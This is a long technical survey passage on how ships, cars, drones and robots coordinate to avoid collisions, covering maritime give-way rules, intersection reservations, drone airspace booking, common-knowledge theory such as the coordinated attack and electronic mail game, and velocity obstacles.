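Rule 8 of the COLREGs requires crews to act "in ample time" to avoid a collision, and to make changes of course or speed large enough for another crew to notice by eye or on radar. They should also avoid a succession of small changes. Rule 16 requires a give-way ship to take early and substantial action, as far as it can. Under Rule 17, the stand-on ship's duty changes as the ships get closer. *The Use of Automatic Identification System Data* (Rowell, 2020), a study of how mariners interpret the rules, gives the wording summarized here.

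| Situation | Give-way ship | Stand-on ship |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of collision | must act early | must hold course and speed |
| Give-way ship is evidently not taking proper action | must still act | may act |
| Give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone | must still act | must act |

The rules give no distance or time at which one row ends and the next begins. The stand-on crew has to judge this from what the other ship does, and the give-way crew may not realise the judgement has changed.

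In the earlier crossing example, the give-way officer planned to turn at 2 nautical miles, but the stand-on officer lost patience at 3. Suppose A is the give-way ship, B is the stand-on ship, and both are travelling at 15 knots on courses that cross at right angles. The table shows how close they come, assuming they turn instantly.

| | A holds its course | A turns 45° to starboard at 2 miles |
|---|---|---|
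| **B holds its course** | collision | 0.77 miles |
| **B turns 30° to port at 3 miles** | 0.78 miles | 22 metres |
| **B turns 30° to starboard at 3 miles** | 0.78 miles | 1.4 miles |

A's late turn and B's early turn to port cancel out because each officer is trying to pass behind the other ship. The officers have almost two and a half minutes between the turns to notice the problem, and about four more before the ships meet. If B turns to starboard instead, A's turn adds to the gap.

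A crew that cannot tell when another ship will turn can at least choose a manoeuvre that will be safe whenever it does. Under Rule 17, a powered stand-on ship that acts early in a crossing should not turn to port to avoid a ship on its port side, unless circumstances leave it no choice. In their standard guide to the rules, Cockcroft and Lameijer advise more generally that a stand-on ship should avoid any action likely to conflict with what the give-way ship may still do.

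Rule 8 also requires crews to keep checking the effect of their action until the other ship is past and clear. Rowell describes a collision in 2000 between two crewed ships, the container ship Werder Bremen and the tanker Martina. Werder Bremen's crew were content to pass starboard to starboard at half a mile and paid the tanker no further attention. Martina's crew feared a head-on collision and turned to pass port to port, which invalidated the prediction Werder Bremen's crew were relying on. The collision cut the tanker in two and killed five people.

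### How far apart ships act

Taylor's probability model is based on 72 simulated encounters handled by twelve mariners. Give-way ships were most likely to turn at about 3.5 miles and stand-on ships at about 2 miles. In the crossing above, A therefore acts later than most give-way ships would, and B acts earlier than most stand-on ships would.

In an older survey, P. V. Davis and colleagues found the same order when they asked experienced navigators when they would act in open sea. On average, the navigators would act at 4.3 miles for a ship to starboard, to which they would have to give way, and at 2.6 miles for a ship to port.

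The gap between Taylor's two distances gives the give-way ship time to act before the stand-on crew loses patience. Two ships crossing at right angles at 15 knots take about four minutes to close from 3.5 miles to 2. If one of them is a 35-knot ferry, they take less than two and a half minutes. The present rules date from a time when most ships travelled at similar speeds, so distances that suited those ships may leave too little time when one ship is much faster.

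The two periods also overlap, because crews differ. Taylor estimated that in about 9% of encounters the stand-on ship would turn first even though the give-way ship was going to turn later. He also concluded that stand-on crews expected the other ship to act about 80% of the time.

M. K. James objected in 1994 that Taylor had treated this expectation as fixed. A crew that has watched another ship come steadily closer without turning should become less confident that it will turn. Let *p* be the chance, at long range, that the give-way ship will act at all. Let *S* be the share of ships intending to act that would still not have done so by the present distance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the remaining chance of a turn as

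*pS*/(*pS* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.9, the chance that the other ship will still turn is 82% when half of the ships that intend to turn would already have done so, and 47% when nine-tenths would have. James applied this approach to Taylor's data and found that stand-on ships turned when the chance had fallen to about 20%. With *p* = 0.9, the formula gives a chance that low only when about 97% of the ships that intend to turn would already have done so.

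Under this rule the stand-on ship waits a long time before acting, but the two ships' actions can still clash, because one in five of the give-way ships that have not turned by then still intend to. The stand-on crew's choice of direction therefore remains important.

Local habits can change these expectations. Christine Chauvin and Salim Lardjane studied 62 crossings between ferries and cargo ships in the Dover Strait, all with human crews. When required to give way, ferries manoeuvred 94% of the time and cargo ships 67%. The researchers inferred an informal rule that the faster ship keeps clear, whichever side it is on.

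A ferry captain who knows this habit has good reason to act before a cargo ship does, because slow cargo ships are harder to turn. But a visiting cargo crew that means to follow the written rule may turn as well. Some ferries that had to give way turned to port and passed ahead to save time, breaking both the written rule and the informal one.

Rowell found other departures from the written rules in recorded ship tracks from Puget Sound, on the US west coast. Ferries often passed starboard to starboard, for example, and took longer routes to stay out of cargo ships' way. The data contained no close encounters. Rowell suggests that the ferry captains and local pilots know each other well enough that they don't need to follow the rules strictly. A newly installed computer would have to learn the same habits before it could predict when those ships would turn.

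### When one ship can no longer avoid a collision alone

The last stage of Rule 17 depends on how well a ship can manoeuvre, as well as on distance. Huang and van Gelder (2020), in *Collision risk measure for triggering evasive actions of maritime autonomous surface ships*, proposed a measure of this. A computer works out every change of course and speed that a ship could achieve, then finds the share that would lead to a collision:

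risk = (reachable manoeuvres that lead to a collision)/(all reachable manoeuvres).

If the value is 0.5, half of the available manoeuvres would still prevent a collision. At 1, the ship can no longer avoid the collision through its own actions.

The closest point of approach, the usual measure of risk, cannot show what share of a ship's manoeuvres would fail. In simulations, Huang and van Gelder placed another ship at many positions around the first, keeping the closest distance the same and the time until it was reached at nine minutes. The share of failing manoeuvres was highest when the other ship was directly to one side, and lower when it was ahead or astern.

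They then changed the strength of the ship's engine and steering. The simulated ship was 88 metres long and travelling at 10 knots, and the other ship was nine minutes away on a collision course. A pass closer than 0.2 miles counted as a collision.

| Available force | Largest change of course | Share of manoeuvres that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30% weaker | 40° | 0.66 |
| standard | 57° | 0.48 |
| 30% stronger | 74° | 0.37 |
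| no limit | 90° | 0.16 |

An alarm that ignored these limits would greatly overstate how many choices the ship had left. A fixed alarm distance has a similar fault, because a less maneuverable ship runs out of choices at a greater distance than a more maneuverable one.

The measure also works with several ships at once. In one test, a single approaching ship ruled out 42% of manoeuvres, and a second ruled out more. A third ruled out no more, because every manoeuvre that would have caused a collision with it would already have caused one with another ship. Checking each pair separately could miss a situation in which a ship can avoid any one of its neighbours but not all of them at once.

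Huang and van Gelder suggest that an operator could postpone the computer's proposed manoeuvre until the value reaches 1. After that, the operator would need to change how the ship's controller works or get the other ship to help. But waiting that long would leave no room for error and would hardly be acting "in ample time", so a sensible trigger would have to be below 1. The value is the share of possible manoeuvres that would lead to a collision, not the probability of a collision for a crew that chooses well.

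The calculation assumes that the other ships will hold their course and speed. A give-way ship can reasonably assume this about a stand-on ship that is following Rule 17. A stand-on ship has a harder task because, to know when it *must* act, it needs the value for the give-way ship, which depends on that ship's engine and steering. The stand-on ship's crew can estimate these from the other ship's size and type, but two computers using different estimates would calculate different times for the last safe moment.

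### Reserving space and time at a junction

The rules at sea need to settle only which of two ships keeps clear, while a busy road junction needs an order for dozens of cars and a time for each to cross. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli, 2020) describes a junction as a shared resource for which cars compete. A method for sharing it must ensure that cars never collide and that every car eventually gets across.

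Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, proposed that driverless cars should book their crossings. A computer at the junction, the intersection manager, divides the junction into a grid of tiles. The booking works as follows:

1. An approaching car sends a request with its expected arrival time and speed, its size, and how quickly it can accelerate and brake.
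2. The manager simulates the car's path and works out which tiles it will occupy at each moment.
3. If another car has already reserved any of those tiles for the same moment, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise it reserves them and sends a confirmation, which includes instructions for the car's speed.
4. A rejected car slows down and tries again. It may not enter without a reservation.

Two cars can be in the junction together if they never need the same tile at the same time. A car that detects it can't keep its reservation cancels it, and one that will be very early tries to book an earlier time.

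Lost messages cause delays but not collisions. If a confirmation is lost, the manager keeps the tiles reserved for a car that hasn't received it, and the car sends another request. Entering without a reservation would be dangerous, but a car never treats the lack of a reply as permission.

The manager handles requests in the order they arrive, but the first car to send one is not always the first in its lane. In early simulations, the car at the front could fail to get a reservation because cars behind it had booked the tiles it needed. Those cars could not use the tiles until it moved, so they eventually cancelled, but other cars behind it could then book the tiles.

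Dresner and Stone's remedy was to estimate each car's distance from the junction by multiplying its arrival speed by the time until it arrives. A car that expects to arrive in 4 seconds at 15 metres per second is about 60 metres away, and a car waiting at the line is at zero. Once the manager has rejected the waiting car's request, it rejects requests from cars further back in that lane until the waiting car gets its turn. The estimate can be wrong when a car is about to change speed, but it is most accurate for slow cars near the junction, which are the ones most likely to get stuck.

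In simulations of balanced traffic with only driverless cars, delays were far shorter than with traffic lights, according to *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024). The paper also describes a later version in which cars bid for reservations, so people in a hurry can go sooner. Bidding changes the order, but cars must still arrive at their reserved times.

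### How much room timing errors take up

A reservation needs a margin because no car arrives at exactly the planned moment. Suppose a junction admits only one car at a time, which is the simplest of the four types of reservation described in the survey *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020). If each car occupies the junction for 1 second and timing is perfect, 3,600 cars can cross in an hour.

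Now suppose each car may be up to 0.25 seconds early or late. In the worst case, one car leaves 0.25 seconds late and the next arrives 0.25 seconds early, so the manager must leave half a second between them. Each crossing then takes up 1.5 seconds, and capacity falls to 2,400 cars an hour.

If each car occupies the junction for *T* seconds and may arrive up to *e* seconds early or late, the junction can handle 3,600/(*T* + 2*e*) cars per hour. The table shows how this capacity changes with *e* when *T* = 1.

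| Largest timing error | Gap between cars | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 3,600 |
| 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 3,000 |
| 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 2,400 |
| 0.5 s | 1 s | 1,800 |
| 1 s | 2 s | 1,200 |

These figures assume that the error has a firm limit. Suppose instead that the errors follow a bell curve, with about 95% of cars arriving within 0.25 seconds of the planned time. Two successive cars would then overlap about once in 430 crossings. At 2,400 cars an hour, that is five or six times an hour. Even with a margin that covers nearly every car, cars therefore still need sensors and brakes for when a neighbour misses its slot.

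Clock errors use up the same margin as driving errors. If just one car's clock is a quarter of a second slow, that car has no margin left for errors in its driving. If every clock at the junction is slow by the same amount, the margin is unaffected because the clocks still match.

Dividing the junction into tiles lets more cars cross at once, but timing errors limit how small the tiles can usefully be. At 15 metres per second, an error of 0.25 seconds moves a car nearly 4 metres. With half-metre tiles, a manager would have to reserve several extra tiles in front of and behind each car.

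### Booking airspace for drones

Drone traffic management applies the same idea to flights over a city. Companies called service suppliers plan flights for drone operators, and several suppliers may work in the same area. They coordinate through a technical standard published by ASTM International, the *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021). (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system.)

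Before a flight, the supplier declares one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and an end time. Two flights conflict if any of their blocks share a point in space and their times overlap. The times include a margin for wind and late departure. If a drone takes 20 seconds to fly through a block and may be 15 seconds early or late, its supplier has to claim the block for 50 seconds. Larger margins make the plan easier to keep to but leave less room for other flights.

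The suppliers use a shared listing service to find each other's flights. It holds only each flight's approximate location and its supplier's contact details, so a planner must ask the other suppliers for the full plans. Each plan has a version number that changes whenever the plan does. When the planner submits a new flight, it includes these numbers to prove that it checked the latest version of every nearby plan. If a plan has changed since the check, the planner must get the new version and check again.

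A flight with higher priority can displace one with lower priority. If flights have equal priority and are not allowed to overlap, the one planned first keeps its place.

The standard also covers drones that depart from their plans. If a drone leaves its declared airspace, or takes off too early or too late, its supplier adds new blocks showing where it may go and notifies the suppliers of nearby flights. The drone can return to normal once it is back within a plan that has no conflicts, but if it stays outside for too long, its flight has to end. Nearby operators may need to plan new routes or have their drones avoid the stray one directly. The standard does not cover last-minute avoidance, so they might use the drone-to-drone messages that Sabet tested.

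In its safety analysis, ASTM estimates that planning flights this way reduces mid-air collisions between drones by a factor of about 100 to 1,000. The benefit depends mainly on how many operators take part and how often drones leave their plans.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested the system with six suppliers between July 2022 and April 2023. The FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) concluded that the standard should work for several suppliers at once. But parts of it still needed work, including how to monitor whether an operator's flights kept to their plans over time.

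### Forty flights at once

The version numbers keep planners from using stale information, but they can slow planning down. Suppose a check takes one second and nearby plans change at random, with one change every three seconds on average. About 72% of checks would finish before anything changed, and about 0.2% of planners would fail five times in a row. If a plan changed every second on average, only about 37% of checks would finish in time, and about 10% of planners would fail five times in a row.

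In a simulation at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Jessen (2025, *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*) tested a sudden burst of flight planning. Two suppliers had 40 flights planned over a city when the authorities restricted part of the airspace, as they might for an important visitor. All 40 needed new plans. At the same time, a drone already in the air could no longer keep to its plan, perhaps because of strong wind. It had 60 seconds to get a new one before it would have to declare an emergency procedure and possibly end its flight early.

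Jessen found that when the suppliers submitted all 40 plans within 30 seconds, the 95th-percentile time for a conflict check was nearly 30 seconds. Slow checks took this long because suppliers kept having to start again after another plan changed. The check alone could therefore take up almost half of the airborne drone's available time. The drone also needed time to work out a route, get the operator's approval and receive the new plan.

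Network delay also affected which flights got a place. Under normal conditions, the system always rejected one flight from the first supplier. As Jessen slowed the second supplier's connection to the listing service, that flight became more likely to get a place.

The flight did not have to conflict directly with the delayed flight. Suppose flight X conflicts with Y, and Y conflicts with Z, but X and Z are compatible. If Z books first, Y has to drop out, and X can fly. If a slow connection delays Z, Y may book first and keep X out. The order of booking then depends on the speed of a supplier's connection. An attacker could slow that connection down, or a company could speed up its own by moving its computers closer to the listing service. The ASTM standard has no fairness rules to prevent this, but it requires suppliers to keep records that could help in writing such rules.

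Jessen's suppliers accepted or rejected each plan after up to five attempts, without negotiating or looking for other routes, so more capable planning software might perform better under the same load. The simulation also covered only one invented scenario. But even with a faster computer, every accepted plan can still force other planners to start again. Jessen suggests adding a way for suppliers to take turns, or giving priority to urgent changes. Either could let the airborne drone go ahead of flights that are still on the ground.

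The listing service itself can be fast. In *Permissioned Blockchain in Advanced Air Mobility*, Nunes, Melo and colleagues (2025) tested InterUSS, a widely used version of the service, between two Brazilian states. The median request took about 80–100 milliseconds at rates of up to 30 requests a second. At 50 a second, the service lost about 22% of requests. Brazil's busiest hour in 2024 averaged about nine requests a second, and one forecast for Paris in 2035 comes to about 28.

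Nunes and colleagues spaced out their flights so that none conflicted. Their test therefore measured how quickly the service can record a plan, without the repeated checks that slowed Jessen's suppliers. They also tested a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. It would make disputes about who booked first easier to settle, but at 30 requests a second, half took more than about 0.8 seconds. Slower requests leave more time for other plans to change before a check finishes.

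### The US rule for flights beyond sight

In the United States, these systems depend on a pending rule called Part 108, which would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. A companion rule, Part 146, would cover companies that provide services to drone operators. The FAA published its proposal for Part 108 in August 2025, and Congress gave it 16 months to issue the final version. Ryan reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) that the White House office that reviews federal regulations had held the final rule since 10 July 2026.

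The deadline passed on 7 December without a rule, and the review was still going on the next morning (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Some operators already fly beyond sight under individual waivers, and an industry group wants the final rule to explain how they will move to the new system.

The main dispute is about who must give way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to a drone. The rule would not apply near airports and heliports, in the busier kinds of controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wants to keep right-of-way rules based on how well each aircraft can manoeuvre. It also wants drones to be able to detect and avoid all aircraft, including those that do not broadcast. The FAA reopened public comments on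 these questions in January 2026.

The proposal would give pilots a reason to fit a transmitter, and a drone that receives an aircraft's position can plan around it well in advance. But a pilot without a transmitter would have to see the drone in time to avoid it. FAA guidance allows 12.5 seconds for this. A light aircraft flying at 100 knots covers more than 600 metres in that time, and a small drone is hard to see from that far away.

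## How much must each agent know about what the others know?

When the computer at a junction confirms a car's reservation, the car knows that its tiles are free, but the computer doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. The car could acknowledge it, but then the car wouldn't know whether the acknowledgement had arrived. However many messages they exchange, the sender of the last one can't be sure it arrived. This uncertainty makes guaranteed coordination impossible for some tasks, but avoiding a collision is only sometimes one of them.

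### Mutual and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive for class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that nobody else knows. If one of them says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge, because everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

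In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) use a puzzle to show why the extra layers can matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether either can prove their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes. Bob reasons the same way, so both say yes the second time.

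Without the announcement that somebody was muddy, Alice and Bob would go on saying no forever, even though both could already see that it was true. Alice didn't know that Bob knew it, because her own face might have been clean. With ten muddy children, they need ten layers of "everyone knows that".

The same definitions work for machines. In the version Halpern and Moses use most, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that would look the same to it. Officers on two ships in fog may each see the other ship on radar, so both know about the risk. But neither knows that the other is watching the screen.

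### The coordinated attack

In 1978 the computer scientist Jim Gray described a task for which no finite number of layers is enough. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet and can communicate only by sending a messenger through the valley, where the enemy may capture him.

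General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that, so B sends back an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and if it didn't, A won't attack. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A wouldn't know whether that message arrived.

More messages can't solve the problem. The proof works by removing the last one:

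1. Suppose a plan guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, and that one night it leads them to attack after five messages have arrived.
2. The general who sent the fifth message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also have attacked if the enemy had captured the messenger.
3. The plan never lets one general attack alone, so the other must also attack without receiving the fifth message. Four messages are therefore enough.
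4. The same reasoning removes the fourth message, then the third, the second and the first. The generals would have to attack together without any message getting through, but then B would never have heard of the attack.

No such plan can exist, even for a night when every messenger arrives, because the generals have to allow for nights when one doesn't.

### What Halpern and Moses proved

Halpern and Moses explained this failure with two theorems. One is that whenever a correct plan leads the generals to attack, the attack is common knowledge between them at that moment. A general who attacks under such a plan knows that the other is attacking too. Because this is true of both generals, each also knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

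The other theorem is that when messages may fail to arrive, agents can gain common knowledge only of what would have become common knowledge without any messages. Each delivered message adds one layer of knowledge about what the others know, and common knowledge requires infinitely many layers. Together, the theorems imply that generals who insist on a guarantee that they will attack together will never attack.

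Reliable delivery doesn't give agents common knowledge if its timing is uncertain. Suppose robot R sends robot D a message that always arrives, either at once or exactly one second later. R has to wait a second before it can be sure that D has the message. D can't tell whether the message was delayed, so it has to allow for R still waiting. Each further round of "R knows that D knows" takes another second. After a minute they have completed 60 rounds, but common knowledge requires infinitely many, so they never reach it.

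If both robots read the same perfect clock, R could avoid this by writing in the message the time it was sent. One second after that time, both would know that the message had arrived, and both would know that the other knew. But real clocks differ slightly. Halpern and Moses concluded that, strictly speaking, no new fact becomes common knowledge in a practical system. This applies even to the muddy children, who don't all take in their father's words at exactly the same instant.

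Computers and people coordinate routinely, so most coordination must need something weaker than common knowledge. Halpern and Moses defined three substitutes, each suited to a looser kind of timing. In every row of the table, the agents must also know, with the same timing, that the others meet this condition too.

| Kind of knowledge | When agents know the fact | What they can coordinate |
|---|---|---|
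| common | all at the same instant | actions at exactly the same instant |
| ε-common | all within a period of length ε | actions no more than ε apart |
| timestamped | each when its own clock reads a set time | actions at a set clock time |
| eventual | each at some time | actions that everyone takes sooner or later |

A radio broadcast that is certain to reach every drone within 50 milliseconds gives the drones ε-common knowledge, where ε is 50 milliseconds. If their clocks agree to within ε, timestamped knowledge also gives them ε-common knowledge.

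These substitutes still don't solve the generals' problem, because their messages can get lost. Halpern and Moses proved that no plan can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other will even *eventually* follow. But a plan can make it very likely that the other will follow, if messages are likely enough to arrive.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example in which even agents with a hundred layers of knowledge behave quite differently from agents with infinitely many.

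Two players, called Lizzi and Joanna in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, each choose A or B. On 51% of days conditions are ordinary, and they do best if both choose A. On the other 49% they have an opportunity, and they do best if both choose B. Suppose each player gets 1 if both make the day's best choice, −9 if she alone chooses B, and 0 otherwise.

Only Lizzi can see what kind of day it is. On an opportunity day, her computer emails Joanna's, and the two computers automatically reply to each other until a message gets lost. If each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, the computers send 100 messages on average. The players then see how many messages their own computers sent, and choose what to do.

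- **Lizzi sees an ordinary day.** She chooses A, which is safe.
- **Joanna's computer has received nothing.** Either the day is ordinary (51%) or it is an opportunity day and the email got lost (0.49%). Joanna is 99% sure that it is ordinary and that Lizzi is choosing A, so she chooses A.
- **Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply.** Either her message got lost (1%) or it arrived and the reply got lost (0.99%). The chance that Joanna received nothing, and will choose A, is therefore 50.25%. B would more often lose Lizzi 9 than win her 1, so she chooses A.
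- **Joanna's computer has sent one reply and received no answer.** The same calculation tells her that Lizzi is slightly more likely than not to choose A, so Joanna chooses A too.

The same argument applies to any number of messages. In the only equilibrium in which Lizzi chooses A on ordinary days, both players choose A every day. If she could announce an opportunity over a loudspeaker, both choosing B would also be an equilibrium, worth 1 to each. *Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2000) showed that Rubinstein's result also holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

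The endless replies prevent Lizzi and Joanna from coordinating. Suppose instead that Lizzi's computer sends one message and Joanna's never replies. Lizzi can then choose B on every opportunity day, because she is 99% sure the message arrived. Her average payoff is 0.99 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.90. Joanna chooses B whenever she receives the message, since Lizzi's computer sends it only when Lizzi will choose B. Neither gains by changing her strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

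It succeeds on 99% of opportunity days. On the other 1%, Lizzi alone chooses B, which is the risk the generals refused to take. In the original game, a missing reply makes her doubt that her message arrived, but here she doesn't expect a reply.

A third party can achieve much the same. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players, so neither is always one message behind the other. If the mediator sends each player a separate message, and each message has a 1% chance of being lost, a player who receives one is 99% sure that the other did too, and can choose B. Both players choose B on about 98% of opportunity days, and only one does on about 2%.

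### How sure is sure enough?

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces certainty with a probability *p*. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone thinks it at least *p* likely, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone thinks so, and so on.

This chain is also endless, but it can be established by finding one event to which everyone assigns probability at least *p* whenever it happens. "Both players received the mediator's message" meets this condition with *p* = 0.99. In the electronic mail game, no event that reveals an opportunity meets it for any *p* of one half or more. Wherever the event begins in the sequence of messages, one player thinks it slightly more likely than not that the sequence stopped just before that point.

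When *p* is close to 1, common *p*-belief supports roughly the same equilibrium behaviour as common knowledge, as *Beyond unison*, a paper on people making music together, notes. How close it needs to be depends on the payoffs. Suppose two agents gain 1 each by acting together, an agent that acts alone loses 9, and an agent that does nothing gets 0. An agent that thinks the other will act with probability *p* can expect

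*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9

from acting. This is positive only if *p* is above 0.9, so the agent should act only if it is at least 90% sure of the other. In general, if acting together gains *G* and acting alone loses *L*, the threshold is *L*/(*G* + *L*).

The table shows this threshold for several losses, with *G* = 1. The last column assumes that each message independently has a one-in-five chance of getting lost, and that the receiver always acts if at least one copy arrives.

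| Loss from acting alone | Confidence needed | Copies of the message needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 9 | 90% | 2 |
| 99 | 99% | 3 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 5 |

Agents can therefore meet even a strict threshold over a bad radio link by sending five copies of a message, without acknowledgements. It is harder to ensure that the copies are lost independently and that the receiver acts on the message. A jammed radio loses all five copies at once. If one crew in 20 disobeys its collision-avoidance equipment, as one crew did at Überlingen, the other crew cannot be more than 95% sure of a matching manoeuvre, however many copies are sent.

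### What people do

People attack much more readily than the generals in the proof. In several experiments cited in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017), many people facing close variants of the problem chose the equivalent of attacking after a limited number of messages.

Lederman thinks generals who attack without common belief that both will attack may be perfectly rational. A general who has just received a fourth message can see that their knowledge of each other's knowledge stops at some level, yet still expect any sensible person to attack after three. The proof that rational generals need this common belief also assumes a common belief that both are rational, where a rational general attacks only if he believes the other will. Lederman built models without that assumption, in which rational generals attack without common belief that they will. Each can believe the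 other is rational, believe that the other believes this of him, and so on to any finite number of layers.

This seems the right lesson for mixed traffic. A ship's computer programmed to assume that human officers reason like Rubinstein's players would predict far too much hesitation. But Lederman's argument shows only that attacking can make sense, and predicting what real crews will do also requires data on how often they act.

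Public signals make people more willing to take a joint risk. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people imagined themselves as hunters choosing between a large animal that took two hunters to catch and a small one that took only one. They were more likely to choose the large animal after a smoke signal visible to both hunters than after a series of one-way messages.

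De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether people infer from a public event what everyone knows about everyone else's knowledge. In one scenario, two neighbours saw a car crash in front of them. Participants were on average 88% confident that the neighbours knew about the crash. They were still 73% confident in a statement with six layers of knowledge about knowledge, a number of layers hardly anyone can keep in mind. People seem to treat the event as "out there" for everyone and infer the layers from that.

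A second study used videos, such as one of two security guards watching someone spill coffee. When the guards saw it in full view of each other, 89.5% of participants endorsed a statement with 18 layers. When each guard watched from behind a bookshelf, unaware of the other, 17.5% still endorsed it. These participants were judging characters in a story and had nothing at stake, but their mistake would be dangerous on a ship's bridge, where an officer who has seen an approaching ship may assume too easily that its crew has seen his.

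Designing messages that should work better in theory doesn't reliably change behaviour. Binmore and Samuelson predicted that players in the electronic mail game would pay more attention to messages if sending them was a choice or cost something. Kawagoe and Takizawa's *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission and communication cost* (2012) found little evidence of this in the laboratory, and some results that contradicted it.

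### Does avoiding a collision require common knowledge?

Safe avoidance is impossible if messages may get lost or arrive at uncertain times and several other conditions also hold. The agents will collide unless both manoeuvre, and an agent that manoeuvres alone is worse off than if it had done nothing. Each agent will act only with a guarantee that the other will too, and they can get that guarantee only by exchanging messages during the encounter. Each of these conditions holds in some encounters, but few encounters meet them all.

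Usually only one agent needs to manoeuvre to avoid a collision. In the earlier example of two airliners 35 seconds from a collision, a standard climb by either one was enough. The climbing crew only has to expect that the other aircraft will not climb too. The other crew doesn't need to know about the climb, or to know that anyone else knows about it.

**Acting alone is worse than doing nothing.** A general is safe if he stays on his hill, but a ship on a collision course is in danger if it does nothing. Suppose ship A can avoid ship B by turning, unless B makes a turn that cancels out A's. If A holds its course, either turn by B would avoid the collision. A's computer estimates a 70% chance that B will hold its course, a 20% chance that B will make a compatible turn, and a 10% chance that B will make the cancelling turn.

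| | Chance of collision |
|---|---|
| A holds its course | 70% |
| A turns | 10% |

A should turn, even though it is far from sure what B will do. It would need to reconsider only if B were more likely to make a turn that cancels A's than to make no turn at all.

The calculation changes when the ships would pass narrowly but safely if neither manoeuvred. If A values a narrow pass at 0, a wider one at 1 and a collision at −100, it should turn only if it is just over 99% sure that B will not make the cancelling turn. KIVELI's officer was in roughly this position, because holding course would have narrowly cleared AFINA I, though he could hardly have relied on so small a margin at the time.

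Agents that need a guarantee against conflict can have one without common knowledge if they can stop safely. They only need to avoid both acting, as when two cars meet at a junction, whereas the generals need both to act. A car must know about its reservation before it enters, but the junction's computer never needs confirmation that the car received it.

An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air and a loaded tanker needs a long distance to stop, so their crews have to rely on thresholds like the ones above. The safety of the manoeuvre then depends on how often real crews and equipment do what the others expect.

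Pilots and ships' officers learn their rules long before they meet, whereas the generals begin with no plan and must rely on messages to agree. Halpern and Moses give the example of a red traffic light, whose meaning is common knowledge among licensed drivers because they all had to learn it. Rules of this kind, like the conventions Lewis described, reduce what agents must agree on during the encounter. But they can't establish facts about a particular encounter, such as whether the other officer has noticed the risk.

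The argument is stronger when neither agent can create enough room alone. Two airliners with 15 seconds' warning would gain about 210 feet of separation if one made a standard climb. If they needed 300 feet, one would have to climb and the other descend. Even then, either crew would do better to manoeuvre alone than to wait, as long as the other was unlikely to choose the same direction.

Changing a convention comes closest to the generals' problem. Suppose an operator wants a fleet of drones to switch from passing on the right to passing on the left. Switching alone is dangerous, while carrying on as before is safe. The operator can send every drone the new rule and collect acknowledgements, but must then tell them all to switch, and some may miss that message.

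A deadline avoids this if the operator builds it into the old rule before any drone takes off. The old rule expires at a set time, much as commitments do in Sabet's protocol, and a drone that has not received the new rule must already have landed. All the drones stay on the ground for slightly longer than the largest difference between their clocks. After that, every drone in the air passes on the left, and none needs to know which messages the others received.

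## How do planning and learning algorithms find compatible paths?

A drone that follows a convention such as "pass on the left" still has to choose a speed and direction, often many times a second. Each choice depends on an assumption about what nearby agents will do. The assumption may be that they follow the same avoidance rule, that they optimise objectives the drone can infer, that they exchange messages with it, or that they learned to act by the same method. Each of these four assumptions underlies a family of algorithms, which can fail when the assumption is wrong.

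### Velocity obstacles

Suppose robots A and B, each one metre wide, are 10 metres apart and driving towards each other at 1 metre per second. B's path runs 0.2 metres to A's left. If neither turns, they will collide, because their paths would bring their centres within 0.2 metres of each other after 5 seconds, and the robots touch when that distance is under 1 metre.

Let **r** be B's position relative to A, **w** A's velocity relative to B, and *R* the smallest safe distance between their centres. If both keep their velocities, they collide when

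|**r** − *t***w**| < *R*

at some future time *t*. The velocity obstacle is the set of all relative velocities for which this is true. For round robots it is a cone that starts at zero and opens towards B. To avoid B, A has to move **w** out of the cone.

The smallest change in velocity that lets A avoid a collision is to the right, because B is already slightly to the left. The robots need another 0.8 metres of clearance in 5 seconds, so A has to move right at about 0.16 metres per second while going forward almost as fast as before. B can do the same calculation, and its smallest change is also to its own right. The table shows how close the two centres come.

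| | B drives straight | B moves right at 0.08 m/s | B moves right at 0.16 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A drives straight** | 0.2 m | 0.6 m | 1.0 m |
| **A moves right at 0.08 m/s** | 0.6 m | 1.0 m | 1.4 m |
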